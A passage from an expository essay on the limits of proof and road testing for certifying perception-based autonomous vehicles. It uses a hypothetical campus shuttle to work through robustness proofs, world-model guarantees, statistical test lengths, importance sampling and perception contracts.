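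Smith argued that a proof about the station's software would probably not have exposed the problem, because the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too. Every program works from a model of its surroundings that leaves things out. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal and can miss a bicycle. Logicians had a theory of how a program relates to its model, but nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. In his view, simulation does not make up for this missing theory, because engineers build simulators from the same kind of model.

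In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further by distinguishing algorithms from programs. He described algorithms as logical structures, which are suitable subjects for proof, and programs as causal models of those structures. A program takes effect by running on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee what that machine will do. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing program performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility".

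Ten computer scientists responded with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about how a program executes on hardware. The accusation was not entirely fair. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) quotes Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, as writing that people can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Even McCarthy (1989), who rejects Fetzer's conclusion in his draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, says the goal of verification is to eliminate the need to test a program on cases. But he also lists ways a verified program could still go wrong, including a faulty machine, an incorrect compiler and a specification that fails to describe what the customer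 wanted.

Other replies accepted Fetzer's distinction and asked how much it mattered. In a letter that Barwise discusses, Bevier and two colleagues argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference has no practical consequence. They saw verification as a way to make accurate predictions, with no claim to certainty. Barwise, a logician, treated verification as applied mathematics. In his account, a theorem holds for a mathematical model and applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits, though this fit usually can't be proved. He called the mistake of confusing a model with the thing modelled the "Fallacy of Identification". He also thought models of computers fit better than most.

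Fetzer's considered position was closer to this than his article suggested. In his published reply to the ten, he distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which does apply to them but is inconclusive. He later protested in an online discussion group that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

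For conventional software, experience since then favours the defenders of verification. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, reports that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, the kernel's timing, and whether the interface is the one they intended. Researchers have found bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler, but in its unverified parts. Paulson concludes that bugs do not seem to turn up in verified code. He also rejects the idea that testing could replace proof, because a program that passes its tests may still fail on an odd combination of inputs that nobody tried.

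These successes depend on a close match between the model and the machine. Chip manufacturers achieve this by designing gates to behave like the logical functions in the model and discarding chips that don't. There is no similar process for making pedestrians match the model used to verify a perception system.

McCarthy illustrated the difference between the two kinds of claim with a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for example by requiring it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. A second specification requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, pilots who follow instructions, and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. Whether the program meets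 this one is a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. McCarthy called the first specification "illocutionary" and the second "perlocutionary", terms from the philosophy of language that distinguish giving an order from getting someone to obey it.

The theorem proves that the shuttle's braking controller meets a specification of McCarthy's first kind. To prove that the shuttle stops for people, the developers would need a theory that connects people on the road with entries on the object list, which is the specification they could not write for the detector. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signers of the letter against Fetzer, later described much the same limit as Smith. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models", and that almost all accidents involving software stem from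 unsafe requirements.

### How much a local proof covers

Proofs of local robustness do not need the missing formula because each one covers only a small region around a single labelled photograph. How much they establish about the shuttle depends on how many of the images its camera will record fall inside these regions.

Suppose a camera that records colour images of 32 by 32 pixels photographs a scene twice from the same spot. Random fluctuations in the sensor make the second photograph slightly different. Assume that each of the 3,072 colour values changes independently, by an amount that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2/255, or two brightness steps. A verifier has proved robustness around the first photograph with a radius of 1/255. The second photograph lies in that region only if every value changes by at most one step, which is half a standard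 deviation. For a single value the probability is about 0.383, so for all of them it is

0.383³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻¹²⁸¹

Certifying more photographs would hardly help. No region of this size has a better chance of containing the second photograph, wherever its centre lies, so a million regions could raise the probability to at most about 10⁻¹²⁷⁵. A larger radius makes much more difference:

| Proved radius | Probability for one value | Probability for the whole image |
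|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.383 | about 10⁻¹²⁸¹ |
| 2/255 | 0.683 | about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹ |
| 4/255 | 0.954 | about 10⁻⁶² |
| 8/255 | 0.99994 | 0.82 |

When the radius is four times the standard deviation of the noise, the region contains most repeat photographs. A quieter camera would allow a smaller radius at the same ratio of radius to noise. But the previous section's networks trained for a radius of 8/255 were too inaccurate to serve as pedestrian detectors. Larger images also need a higher ratio. A full high-definition frame has about 6.2 million colour values, and at four standard deviations the probability that the region contains a repeat photograph falls from 0.82 to about 10⁻¹⁷¹.

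These figures account only for sensor noise. If a cloud dims the whole scene by three steps, every pixel changes by more than the 1/255 radius allows. The shuttle travels 0.8 metres between frames, which shifts the edges of nearby objects far more than noise does.

The theorem does not apply to a photograph outside the region. The network may still classify the photograph correctly, and for an ordinary scene it usually will, but the reason to expect this is the network's record on test images, not the proof.

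### Images from a generator

Some researchers describe larger and more meaningful sets of images by using a program that draws them. Call this generator g, and let z be its settings, such as a pedestrian's distance, the pedestrian's sideways position and the brightness of the scene. The property to prove becomes

for all z in Z: φ(z, N(g(z)))

where Z is a range of settings. This gets round the lack of a formula for pedestrians. Because z includes the place where the generator drew the pedestrian, φ can simply require the detector to report someone within half a metre of it.

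The generator is often a neural network, so a verifier can treat it and the perception network as one network and bound the output in the usual way. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), an image generator that follows an instruction. The generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier must show that a second network's estimate stays close to that distance. In related work on aircraft taxiing, the generator draws the view from the aircraft for a given position and heading on the taxiway. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-COMP entrants also attempted a benchmark for distribution shift, in which the generator imitates a type of change in the images.

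For such a theorem to cover a real camera frame x, the generator must be able to draw something close enough to it. If the proof allows for a further change of up to ε in each pixel, the requirement is

there is a z in Z with ‖x − g(z)‖∞ ≤ ε

The noise calculation applies here too. Even a generator that reproduced each scene perfectly except for sensor noise would meet this condition only if ε were several times as large as the noise.

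A bigger problem is that nobody can check the condition for scenes nobody has thought of. Suppose the shuttle's generator has settings for distance, clothing and light, and a verifier proves that the detector finds the pedestrian at every combination. The student behind the cardboard matches no combination, so the theorem does not cover that encounter. The developers can add cardboard to the generator only after they have thought of it or it has caused trouble. A generator trained on photographs has the same gap, because if none of them shows a person behind a large flat object, it will probably never draw one. The detector may have learned from the same photographs, in which case the theorem is most likely to omit the scenes for which the detector had the least training.

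A hand-built simulator gives developers more control over the scenes. VerifAI, a toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, varies the contents of a simulated scene and checks a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. In one experiment, a simulated car had to steer round a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. VerifAI varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. When the broken-down car was orange, the network failed to detect the cones, so the lane change started too late and the cars collided.

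A test drive could easily miss such a rare combination. The search could find it because the researchers had included colour among the settings. If they had made every broken-down car white, the search would have missed the error. VerifAI also samples scenes without covering the whole range of settings, so a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

Other work proves properties of images from a moving camera. The MetaRoom benchmark varies the camera's movements inside a modelled room, so a real camera could plausibly take every image in the set. However, the proofs cover only tiny movements, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The developers would need tens of thousands of such proofs to cover the 0.8 metres that the shuttle travels between two frames, for one direction of movement in one fixed scene.

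Matching simulation to reality is still an open problem for autonomous systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and colleagues organised, lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the field's main challenges. In one of its case studies, engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, including choosing a good grasping point and avoiding collisions. They checked the system by proof and by monitoring it as it ran. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation turned out not to suit the physical hardware's limitations.

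### Is the limit one of logic?

The obstacles so far have been missing specifications, small regions and imperfect models. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues for a more fundamental obstacle that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. Sensor noise makes most camera frames complex in this sense.

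Hasan encodes a single episode as a string x, which contains the system's input, its output and the policy that the output must follow. P(x) means that the output complies. His theorem concerns any sound formal theory T whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For every sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose, for contradiction, that T proves a statement of the form K(x) > n for some very large n. A short program could then list the proofs of T, stop at the first one that establishes a statement of this form for that n, and print the x it mentions. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log n bits, so for large n the total is less than n bits. The statement K(x) > n would then be false, because a program shorter than n bits prints x, and a sound theory cannot prove a false statement.

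The proof is valid, but it does not depend on compliance. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory of this kind cannot prove K(x) > n once n is large enough, and adding P(x) to the statement cannot make it easier to prove. Hasan draws a broader corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant episodes above a given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier that certifies compliance has to prove only P(x), not that x is complex.

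Suppose the policy requires the shuttle to stop at least one metre from every pedestrian on its object list. Each episode's record contains a noisy camera frame, the object list and the shuttle's stopping position. However complex the frame is, a simple program can read the positions, subtract them and compare the results with one metre. If the episode complies, the record of that calculation is a proof of P(x). The same is true of any policy whose compliance a computer can calculate, so a single verifier can certify every compliant episode, however complex.

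Hasan's proposed remedy is also hard to reconcile with his corollary. He recommends that each output come with a proof of compliance for a checker to examine. If every compliant output had a proof that the checker accepted, the checker would be a fixed verifier of the kind the corollary rules out.

Checking a typical detector on every possible image is logically possible, because the detector performs a fixed number of steps on each image and a digital camera can record only finitely many images. No program can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but that limit does not rule out this check. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the check would take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ runs, which is impossible in practice. Even if a computer could finish, the developers would have no right answers to compare with the results, because they still could not define which images show a pedestrian.

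### Guarantees relative to a world model

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach to AI safety that makes a model of the world an explicit part of the proof. This world model would describe mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would produce a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had already made bolder claims for proof, including that people could model physical and social systems precisely enough to show that an AI system cannot do certain things.

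Critics of both proposals have revived Smith's objection. Engineers formally verified part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved properties of its design, and nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Despite enormous investment, no driverless car comes with a proof that it will not crash. The critics also ask how anyone could confirm that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. For the shuttle, someone would have to keep checking the brakes and cleaning the lens for as long as it runs, because the theorem about the controller assumes that the brakes perform as stated.

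One defence is that critics treat the more cautious proposal as if it made the bolder claims. Some of the suggested guarantees are quite narrow. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser will never produce certain listed pathogens does not require simulating the human body, because the machine only has to compare each requested sequence with the list. This defence is good when the property concerns data the machine handles directly, but it helps less with perception, where the property concerns people in the street and the machine receives only pixels.

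The other defence is that a world model can include uncertainty, so that the result is a bound on the probability of harm. How much such a bound is worth depends on the model's accuracy:

P_world(harm) ≤ P_model(harm) + d

Here d is the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in the world. In the long-tail example, 1 encounter in 1,000 belonged to the tail. If the world model contains no tail scenes, it gives them a probability of zero instead of 0.001, so d is at least 0.001. Even if the verifier proved that harm has a probability below one in a billion in the model, this inequality would not give a bound for the real shuttle below 1 encounter in 1,000.

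The developers could use a more cautious model, reserving some probability for unknown scenes and assuming that the shuttle fails in all of them. The theorem would then account for the cardboard even if nobody had thought of it. But the reserved probability would make up most of the bound, and the developers could not derive it from the detector or the braking controller. They would have to estimate it from what the shuttle encounters on the road.

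## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

The developers can also test the detector on the road. They run the shuttle along its route with a safety driver on board, then someone reviews the recordings and counts the encounters in which the detector failed. This doesn't require a formula for "pedestrian", because a person can see who was in the shuttle's path. It also covers rare scenes that nobody thought of, if they occur during the test. The drawback is that it takes a large number of encounters.

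### Testing without a failure

Suppose the detector's pfd is p and the encounters are independent. The detector gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the pfd is below p, the test must be long enough that a detector at that limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, this becomes

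n ≈ 3 / p

To show that the shuttle's detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 50 encounters a day, that takes 20 months.

Shorter tests can pass detectors that fall well short of the target. The detector in the long-tail example misses about 1 pedestrian in 2,000, yet it has a 60 per cent chance of completing 1,000 encounters without a miss. Its chance of completing 30,000 is about 1 in 4 million. But the longer test also rejects most detectors that only just meet the target. Even a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. To have a 90 per cent chance, a detector must be about 28 times better than the target.

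The 95 per cent figure measures how reliably the test rejects a bad detector. A detector that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before testing.

The same formula applies to the probability that a world model assigns to unknown scenes. If 3,000 encounters produce no scene outside the model, the developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that such scenes make up at most 1 encounter in 1,000. To lower the assigned probability to one in a million, they would need 3 million encounters without such a scene.

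### Allowing for failures

A test that permits one failure has to count two ways of passing, with no failures or with exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The solution is n ≈ 4.74 / p, so a single miss raises the requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,400. Adding further terms to the sum gives the requirement for two or more misses.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed to show 1 in 10,000 | Time at 50 a day |
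|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 47,400 | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3.4 years |
| 5 | 105,100 | 5.8 years |

A good detector is more likely to pass a longer test that allows more failures. The detector that misses 1 in 20,000 passes 57 per cent of the time when the test allows five. However, the developers have to choose a row of the table before they start. If they plan for no failures, see one and then extend the test to 47,400 encounters, they give a detector at the limit a second chance, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

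### Millions of miles and billions of hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this reasoning to whole vehicles. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

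Injuries are much more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the formula requires only about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock accept that test driving could settle that comparison.

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on a single machine. The requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

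At the time, some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests with reliability growth models. These models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as it falls with each bug fix, then extrapolate the curve. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs per second, the last of those 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

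Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because frequent faults tend to appear first, so each repair removes a rarer fault than the last and improves the program less. Retraining a detector is probably similar. The developers will soon see the confusions that happen every week, but each kind of rare scene in the shuttle example turns up only once in a million encounters.

They also asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of surviving another t hours is

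t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Their argument was about what anyone can demonstrate before a system has years of use behind it, and they did not claim that such reliable systems cannot exist. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990.

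### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian inference uses what the developers knew before the test, which the rule n ≈ 3 / p leaves out. It starts from a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of the pfd, and updates it with the test results. However, nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a new vehicle, and when a test produces few failures or none, the details of the prior can decide the result.

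Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the system meets an ambitious goal ε, plus a floor below which no failure rate can realistically fall. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits these statements and gives the least support to the claim. For a test without failures, this worst case has two possibilities. Either the system only just meets the goal, or it is only just worse than the limit p that the assessor wants to establish. After n failure-free encounters, the confidence that the pfd is at most p is at least

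θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the shuttle's developers aim for a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in a million and want 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 in 10,000. The table gives the number of failure-free encounters they need.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

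When Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to the figure of 275 million miles, it falls to 69 million with 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million with 10 per cent.

The drawback of this approach appears in the last row of the table, where developers who are confident enough beforehand don't have to drive at all. The safety claim then depends on what justified their confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned detector gives less reason for confidence because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, failures of such components are too easy to find for anyone to assume the components might be perfect. No amount of driving can establish a limit stricter than ε either, because the assessor has stated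 no confidence in one. In a 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the method's developers acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove.

If the assessor also assumes that no detector can do better than 1 miss in a billion, a single miss during the test raises the requirement in the 90 per cent row from 7,500 encounters to about 123,000. The worst case changes because a detector that good would almost never miss during the test, so the miss is strong evidence that the detector is one of the bad ones.

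Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the type of failure matters too. They consider software that either allows or overrides a vehicle's planned manoeuvre, and so can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Distinguishing these errors in the log makes no difference until the first failure. After one failure of a known type, an assessor who has assumed only a minimum for the total error rate cannot regain 95 per cent confidence, however long the software then runs without failing. This is because a good system might make almost no errors of that type, so even one could rule out the possibility that the software is good.

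If the log records only that one failure occurred, and not its type, the same assessor needs a finite number of further successes. Discarding information appears to justify more confidence, which is why Salako and Muhammad call conclusions from such logs dangerously optimistic. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of error no longer needs infinitely many successes. The error rates Salako and Muhammad use, around 1 in 10 billion, are illustrative and not from a real vehicle. The shuttle's log should record missed pedestrians and phantom ones separately.

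### Oversampling rare scenes

A simulator can produce rare scenes on request. Importance sampling uses this to estimate a failure probability in fewer runs. Testers draw scenes from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, and correct for this by giving each failure the weight

w(x) = OP(x) / q(x)

where OP is the operational profile. The estimated pfd is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of runs.

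Suppose the sun is low behind the pedestrian in 1 simulated encounter in 1,000. The detector misses 1 in 20 of these pedestrians and, in the simulator, nobody else. Its simulated pfd is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. In 10,000 runs drawn from the operational profile, the developers would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If they instead put low sun in half the runs, they would see about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then

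250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00005

with a typical error of about 6 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs for the same precision.

Even so, these runs do not establish a limit of 1 in 10,000. The 5,000 encounters in normal light produced no misses, but by the rule n ≈ 3 / p, this shows only that the miss rate in normal light is below 0.0006. A single miss among them, with a weight of about 2, would have added 0.0002 to the estimate, four times the low-sun contribution. The developers therefore need tens of thousands of runs in normal light as well. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, warn that a badly chosen q can make an estimate less precise than ordinary sampling would.

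A method by Elizabeth Dietrich and colleagues reduces this danger. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, describes it. Testers first use early runs to train a statistical model that estimates the boundary between safe behaviour and failure. They then concentrate on the dangerous region, while still drawing some runs from normal operation, and calculate an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. In simulations of adaptive cruise control and a flying drone, the method gave tighter limits than ordinary sampling. Both simulations tested motion control, so they do not show how well the method would work for a detector that reads images.

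Adaptive stress testing searches for failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and gets larger rewards for failures that are likely to occur in practice. It might find that the shuttle's detector loses people who pause beside a lamp post. Scher and colleagues note that such reinforcement-learning searches look for failures or for the most likely one, which is a different task from estimating how often failures happen. The developers could use what the search finds to choose q.

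Shuo Feng and colleagues combined learned behaviour with reweighting in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and tested a real automated car among them on physical test tracks. They report that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The result depends on knowing how often human drivers make such manoeuvres. The method mainly speeds up tests of how the car copes with traffic, and would not make unusual sights, such as a student with a sheet of cardboard, appear any sooner.

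Reweighting can correct only for failures that the simulator can produce. In the long-tail example, a simulator with no tail scenes would put the detector's pfd at 0.00001, about 50 times too low. More runs would only narrow the interval around that wrong estimate. A simulator can also include a scene but omit what makes the detector fail in it, for example by rendering a low sun without the flare it causes in a real lens.

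### Failure rates in recent work

Some simulations take a detector's failure rate as an input instead of running the detector. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes a perception failure probability of 1 in 1,000 in some experiments and 1 in 10,000 in others, and finds visibly more accidents at the higher rate.

*CODEI* (2025) runs trained object detectors on real sensor recordings, such as the nuScenes driving dataset, and estimates an interval for the rate of missed objects, separately for different classes, appearances and environments. This is more informative than one average, but it leaves less data for each estimate. If a kind of object appears 300 times and the detector never misses it, the data still show only that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly notes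 that estimating the failure rates of reliable components takes a lot of data, and recommends stating the uncertainty along with the rate.

### What rare failures do to the assumptions

The test lengths above all assume independent encounters. Frames within an encounter are not independent, and assuming they are can leave out almost all of the risk. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed each frame independently with probability 0.1, the chance of missing all 14 frames in a given series would be 1 in 10¹⁴. But if something such as glare hides the vehicle throughout 1 approach in 10,000, at least 1 approach in 10,000 ends in a crash.

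Whole encounters can be related too. The shuttle may pass the same students every morning, under the same low sun. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, represent such dependence by the probability Λ that the next run fails if the last one did. When failures cluster in this way, the required number of failure-free encounters becomes roughly

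n ≈ 3 / [p(1 − Λ)]

With Λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so the shuttle needs 300,000 encounters instead of 30,000. The developers can hardly measure Λ in a test that produces no failures.

The tests must also follow the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Testing during quiet weeks would be little help in predicting reliability during the campus carnival, when the long-tail detector misses ten times as many pedestrians. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because every weight depends on the profile. If the weights assume low sun in 1 encounter in 1,000 but it actually occurs in 1 in 250, the estimate is four times too low.

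Finally, the software must not change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse it could make the program. Retraining may alter every weight in a detector, so the old version's test results are only indirect evidence about the new one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version would need after the old one had driven 69 million without a death. If an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 per cent confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did, because the assessor no longer has the same direct confidence that the software meets the goal.

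Frequent updates are normal during development. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of road tests by the driverless-car company Waymo, during which the software kept changing. If the shuttle's developers retrained their detector every month and counted only encounters with the current version, they would have about 1,500 encounters. If the detector missed no one in those encounters, the developers could claim that it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 500.

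## Can a verified controller make up for imperfect perception?

The shuttle's developers would need 20 months of testing, without a failure or a change to the software, to show that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. They may do better by requiring less of the detector. If the braking controller can tolerate reports that are somewhat late or inaccurate, only some of the detector's errors are dangerous, and the developers can try to prove which ones.

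### Braking with a margin

Engineers call this way of dividing a proof assume-guarantee reasoning. As *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the engineer states what each component may assume, verifies what the component guarantees under those assumptions, and combines the results into a claim about the whole system. A camera-guided vehicle is usually divided into an observer, which covers everything from the scene to the estimate, and a controller, which acts on the estimate. A perception contract is a stated bound on the observer's error, and the rest of the system is proved safe provided the error stays within that bound.

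Suppose the detector reports a distance r for a pedestrian whose true distance is d, and the contract is that r is always within 10 per cent of d:

0.9d ≤ r ≤ 1.1d

From 8 metres per second the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop, as before, provided that the half-second delay now includes the wait for the next camera frame. A controller that waited for a report of 12 metres could brake too late, because the detector might report 12.1 metres for a pedestrian who is only 11 metres away. The developers therefore set the threshold at

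1.1 × 12 = 13.2 metres

When the pedestrian is 12 metres away, the reported distance is at most 13.2 metres, so the shuttle has started its braking sequence by then and stops in time.

The margin makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, because a pedestrian 14.7 metres away may also be reported at 13.2 metres, and the shuttle then stops 2.7 metres early. If the contract allowed errors of 30 per cent, the threshold would be 15.6 metres and the shuttle might brake for someone more than 22 metres away.

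The contract must also cover every other measurement the controller uses. If the shuttle's true speed is 8.8 metres per second when the speedometer shows 8, it needs 4.4 + 8.8² / 8 ≈ 14.1 metres to stop. To allow for that error as well, the developers would have to raise the threshold to 15.5 metres.

### A pedestrian with no reported distance

The inequality applies only if the detector reports a distance, r. If the detector never finds the student behind the sheet of cardboard, there is no r, so the contract is broken and the theorem does not apply. A larger margin would not help, because the controller has no number to compare with the threshold. A complete contract therefore requires that every pedestrian in the shuttle's path has an entry on the object list and that the distance in the entry is accurate enough.

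An evaluation can easily test only the second condition. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the detector reports 998 pedestrians, all within 10 per cent of their true distance, and misses the other two. A table of distance errors would show that every report met the bound, but the contract failed in the two encounters where the detector missed the pedestrian, and the shuttle would not have braked in either.

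A controller can do more about late detections, because it can drive the shuttle slowly. At 4 metres per second the shuttle needs only 4 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view at 40 metres, the detector has 9 seconds, or 90 frames, to find them, compared with 35 frames at full speed. Driving slowly therefore helps when a detector recognises people only at close range. If the cardboard hides the student throughout the approach, it makes the collision less severe but does not prevent it.

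The developers could also reverse the default, so that the shuttle drives only where the perception system reports free space. An empty object list would no longer be enough to keep it moving. But the proof would still depend on an assumption about perception, that the system never reports free space where a person is standing. This assumption may be easier to support, since the system only has to detect that something is there, not recognise it as a person.

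### Deriving a contract from the controller

The 10 per cent in the example was arbitrary. Developers can instead work backwards from the safety requirement to find the largest errors the controller can tolerate.

Take the shuttle's steering. Let x be its offset to the right of the lane's centre, in metres, and let the camera estimate this as x + e, where e is the error. At each step the controller steers back by half the estimated offset, so the new offset is

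x − ½(x + e) = ½(x − e)

The shuttle must stay within 0.4 metres of the centre. If x starts in that range and the error is never larger than 0.4 metres, the new offset is at most ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 metres. The same argument applies to every later step, so the shuttle never leaves the range. Mathematicians call a condition that stays true after every step an invariant.

Limiting the error to 0.4 metres everywhere is stricter than necessary. The invariant holds as long as x − e lies between −0.8 and 0.8. In the centre of the lane, the camera can be wrong by up to 0.8 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, it can overestimate the offset by up to 1.2 metres but underestimate it by only 0.4, because an underestimate leaves the shuttle too far to the right. The resulting contract gives the developers of the camera software a precise target and shows which errors matter.

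Angello Astorga, Sayan Mitra and colleagues developed this approach in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). Their method searches for a formula that preserves the controller's invariant and fits the errors a vision system makes on a finite set of images. They tried it on an electric vehicle that tracks a lane and a farm robot that follows rows of crops, then checked the contracts against further images. The proof that the contract keeps the vehicle in its lane covers every state in the model, but the evidence that the camera software meets the contract comes from images. How often the software violates the contract therefore has to be estimated by sampling, which requires the test lengths given in the previous section.

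### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known driving rule of this conditional kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS defines safe distances, and says how a car must respond when it no longer has one. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

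d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car may brake as hard as B. With both cars at 20 metres per second, ρ = 0.5, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8, the rear car must keep about 43 metres behind. For an obstacle that stands still and a vehicle that does not accelerate during the delay, the formula reduces to the shuttle's calculation and gives 12 metres.

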